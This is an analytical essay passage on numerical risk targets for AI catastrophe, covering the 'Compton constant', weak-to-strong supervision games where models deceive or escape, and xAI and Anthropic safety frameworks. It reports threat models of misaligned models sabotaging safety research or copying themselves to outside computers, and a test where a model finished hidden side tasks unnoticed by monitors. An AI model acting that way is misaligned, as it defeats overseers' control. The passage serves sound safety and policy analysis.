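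Russell's starting point is 1,000 times stricter than the American limit for core damage, though designers have calculated rates roughly that low for some newer reactors. The same article quotes estimates of 10% to 25% from heads of AI companies for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. How far a 10% risk exceeds Russell's limit depends on the period it covers. Spread evenly over a century, it comes to 0.1% per year, which is 100,000 to a million times the limit. Over a decade, it comes to about 1% per year, which is ten times higher still.

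These estimates are opinions that nobody can check the way engineers check a pump's failure rate. But even if they were 1,000 times too high, they would still exceed Russell's limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

Russell's limit gives the strictest target in this section. If any one of 3.65 trillion interactions a year could independently cause extinction, each would need a failure probability between about 2^-68 and 2^-72, which is at least 2^56 times larger than 2^-128. But copies of one model would share any hidden goal, so it makes more sense to apply Russell's limit to our credence that deploying the model will end in disaster. Russell has also urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence",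 according to NDTV.

Engels and colleagues, who include the physicist Max Tegmark, gave a name to a similar quantity. Their "Compton constant" is the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI system. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. In a story they call apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test after estimating a chance of less than 3 × 10^-5 that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. (In the version that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, the limit was three in a million.)

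They also tried to measure how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones, using four games in which one model tried to deceive another or escape its control. From these games they extrapolated to a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. When the final model was 400 points stronger than the trusted one on the chess-style Elo scale, a lead that normally means winning ten games out of eleven, supervision succeeded between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time. The 51.7% came from judging debates, where a judge who guesses is right half the time.

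Those rates don't apply directly to real systems, because models told to play a villain in a short game may behave very differently from models that try to escape without being told to. If they did apply, the Compton constant would be between about 48% and 91%. The experiments mainly show that people can define and estimate this kind of probability, and the estimates are far above the reactor limits that inspired the work.

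They add that the risk accumulates if people have to repeat the supervision. If each round independently fails with probability p, the number of rounds until the chance of having kept control falls to one half is

ln(1/2)/ln(1 − p).

With one round a year and a 10% chance of failure per round, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after 6.6 years. At Compton's supposed limit of 3 × 10^-5 per round, that takes about 23,000 years. The time grows in proportion to the interval between rounds, so slowing the release of more powerful models could help as much as better supervision.

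Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about relying on such numbers. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which require new safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. They would prefer to base decisions on risk, but think current estimates are too unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the latter.

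For a risk that exists without AI, such as a biological attack, they suggest limiting the absolute increase that AI causes. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. They also describe a common rule with two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

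### What developers and regulators use now

Few developers have published a failure rate that a model must meet before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies capability thresholds as a common element across twelve companies' policies.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) allowed the release of a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry (about 2^-4) and its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was below 1 in 2 (2^-1). If each restricted question independently had a 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who asked 14 of them would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. The dishonesty limit equals the attack success rate for machine learning in Carlini's table.

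*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the same limits in an earlier version of the policy "near-meaningless" and argued that meeting them was little evidence of safety. It also objected that xAI had played down one coding model's MASK result because few people would use the model as a general assistant, although the policy made no such exception.

The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and omits the earlier numbers. It promises acceptance criteria, risk tiers and safety margins without giving a figure for any of them. It follows the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

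The Code doesn't set an acceptable probability of harm. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Each company therefore chooses its own limit, which the European Commission can question.

Anthropic describes risk levels in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from a new model, Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*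 (2026) reported that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic said in September that it changed the rating because incidents in tests of its models' hacking abilities had made it less certain, and that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. It did not give a probability for either rating. Readers can tell that the company is more worried than before, but not whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

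The August report does contain a detailed argument, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could lead to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It separates misalignment that people have already observed from kinds that may have gone unnoticed. For each kind, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the harm is to get past the company's countermeasures. It again gives its ratings in words, from "very low" to "high".

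Verbal ratings are difficult to multiply. For misalignment that people have already observed, the ratings are "high" for its likelihood, "low" for the expected harm and "low" for the chance that countermeasures fail. If "low" means a probability of 10% in both cases, the product of the three is at most 1 in 100. If it means 1 in 1,000, the product is at most 1 in a million.

Part of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably have to act many times to do serious harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. In one test, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden side task unnoticed in 22% of attempts without extended thinking and 13.9% with it. At 22%, the chance that five independent attempts would all go unnoticed is about 1 in 2,000, but a trick that gets past the monitor once may well do so again. The argument is also weaker when a single success would be irreversible, a case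 Anthropic argues separately.

### Should the target be a number?

Supporters of numerical targets want companies to commit to a limit before they know the result, because companies can easily decide afterwards that whatever risk remains is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths per year, would also let a company compare the risk of a cyberattack with that of a biological attack and spend its safety budget accordingly.

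People can agree to describe a risk with the same phrase and still disagree about how likely it is. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, later asked them what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Critics reply that a number nobody can verify may mislead people more than a vague word, because it looks like a measurement. A target also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which is easy with so little data. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, accept both points. They suggest that different outside assessors estimate separate steps of a scenario, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final number.

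There was a similar dispute about nuclear power. In 1975, a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that the risk from American reactors was very small. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, because reviewers had found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small coolant leak and mistakes by its operators. The study's overall figure was doubtful, but the work of estimating it had identified small leaks and human error as larger dangers than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

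Many critics of numerical targets prefer a structured argument, sometimes called a safety case, which breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. Outsiders can check such an argument even when it contains no probabilities. Anthropic concluded in its first Risk Report, from February 2026, that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

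But a structured argument can be as weak as a number. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* welcomes Anthropic's effort to formalise the risk but calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy". Several treat the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none, which is convincing only if models can't hide it.

Both approaches can also miss simple mistakes. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons requests were not running on exchanges with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even if a filter missed only one dangerous request in a million, that rate would not apply to the 133 million exchanges that never reached it.

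The two sides disagree less than it seems, because aviation and nuclear engineers use both methods. They calculate failure rates when they have data on parts, and otherwise argue from design and working practices. For AI, numerical targets seem most useful for common, countable failures such as mistaken payments, where a company can check its records against the target every month. For catastrophes, a target such as 2^-52 can't serve as a pass mark, but it indicates how strong the safety argument has to be. A safety case that depends mainly on a few thousand clean tests falls about 40 bits short of that target, and evidence other than testing has to make up the difference.

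A company can also accept a higher failure probability if it limits the harm each failure can do. Suppose an agent makes ten million payments a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If ordinary software outside the model refuses any payment above $100, the 1,000 errors cost at most $100,000. Lowering the cap to $10 reduces the maximum loss as much as making the agent ten times more reliable, and an engineer can check the cap by reading a few lines of code. Nobody has found an equally simple cap for dangerous information, since a single answer may be all an attacker needs.
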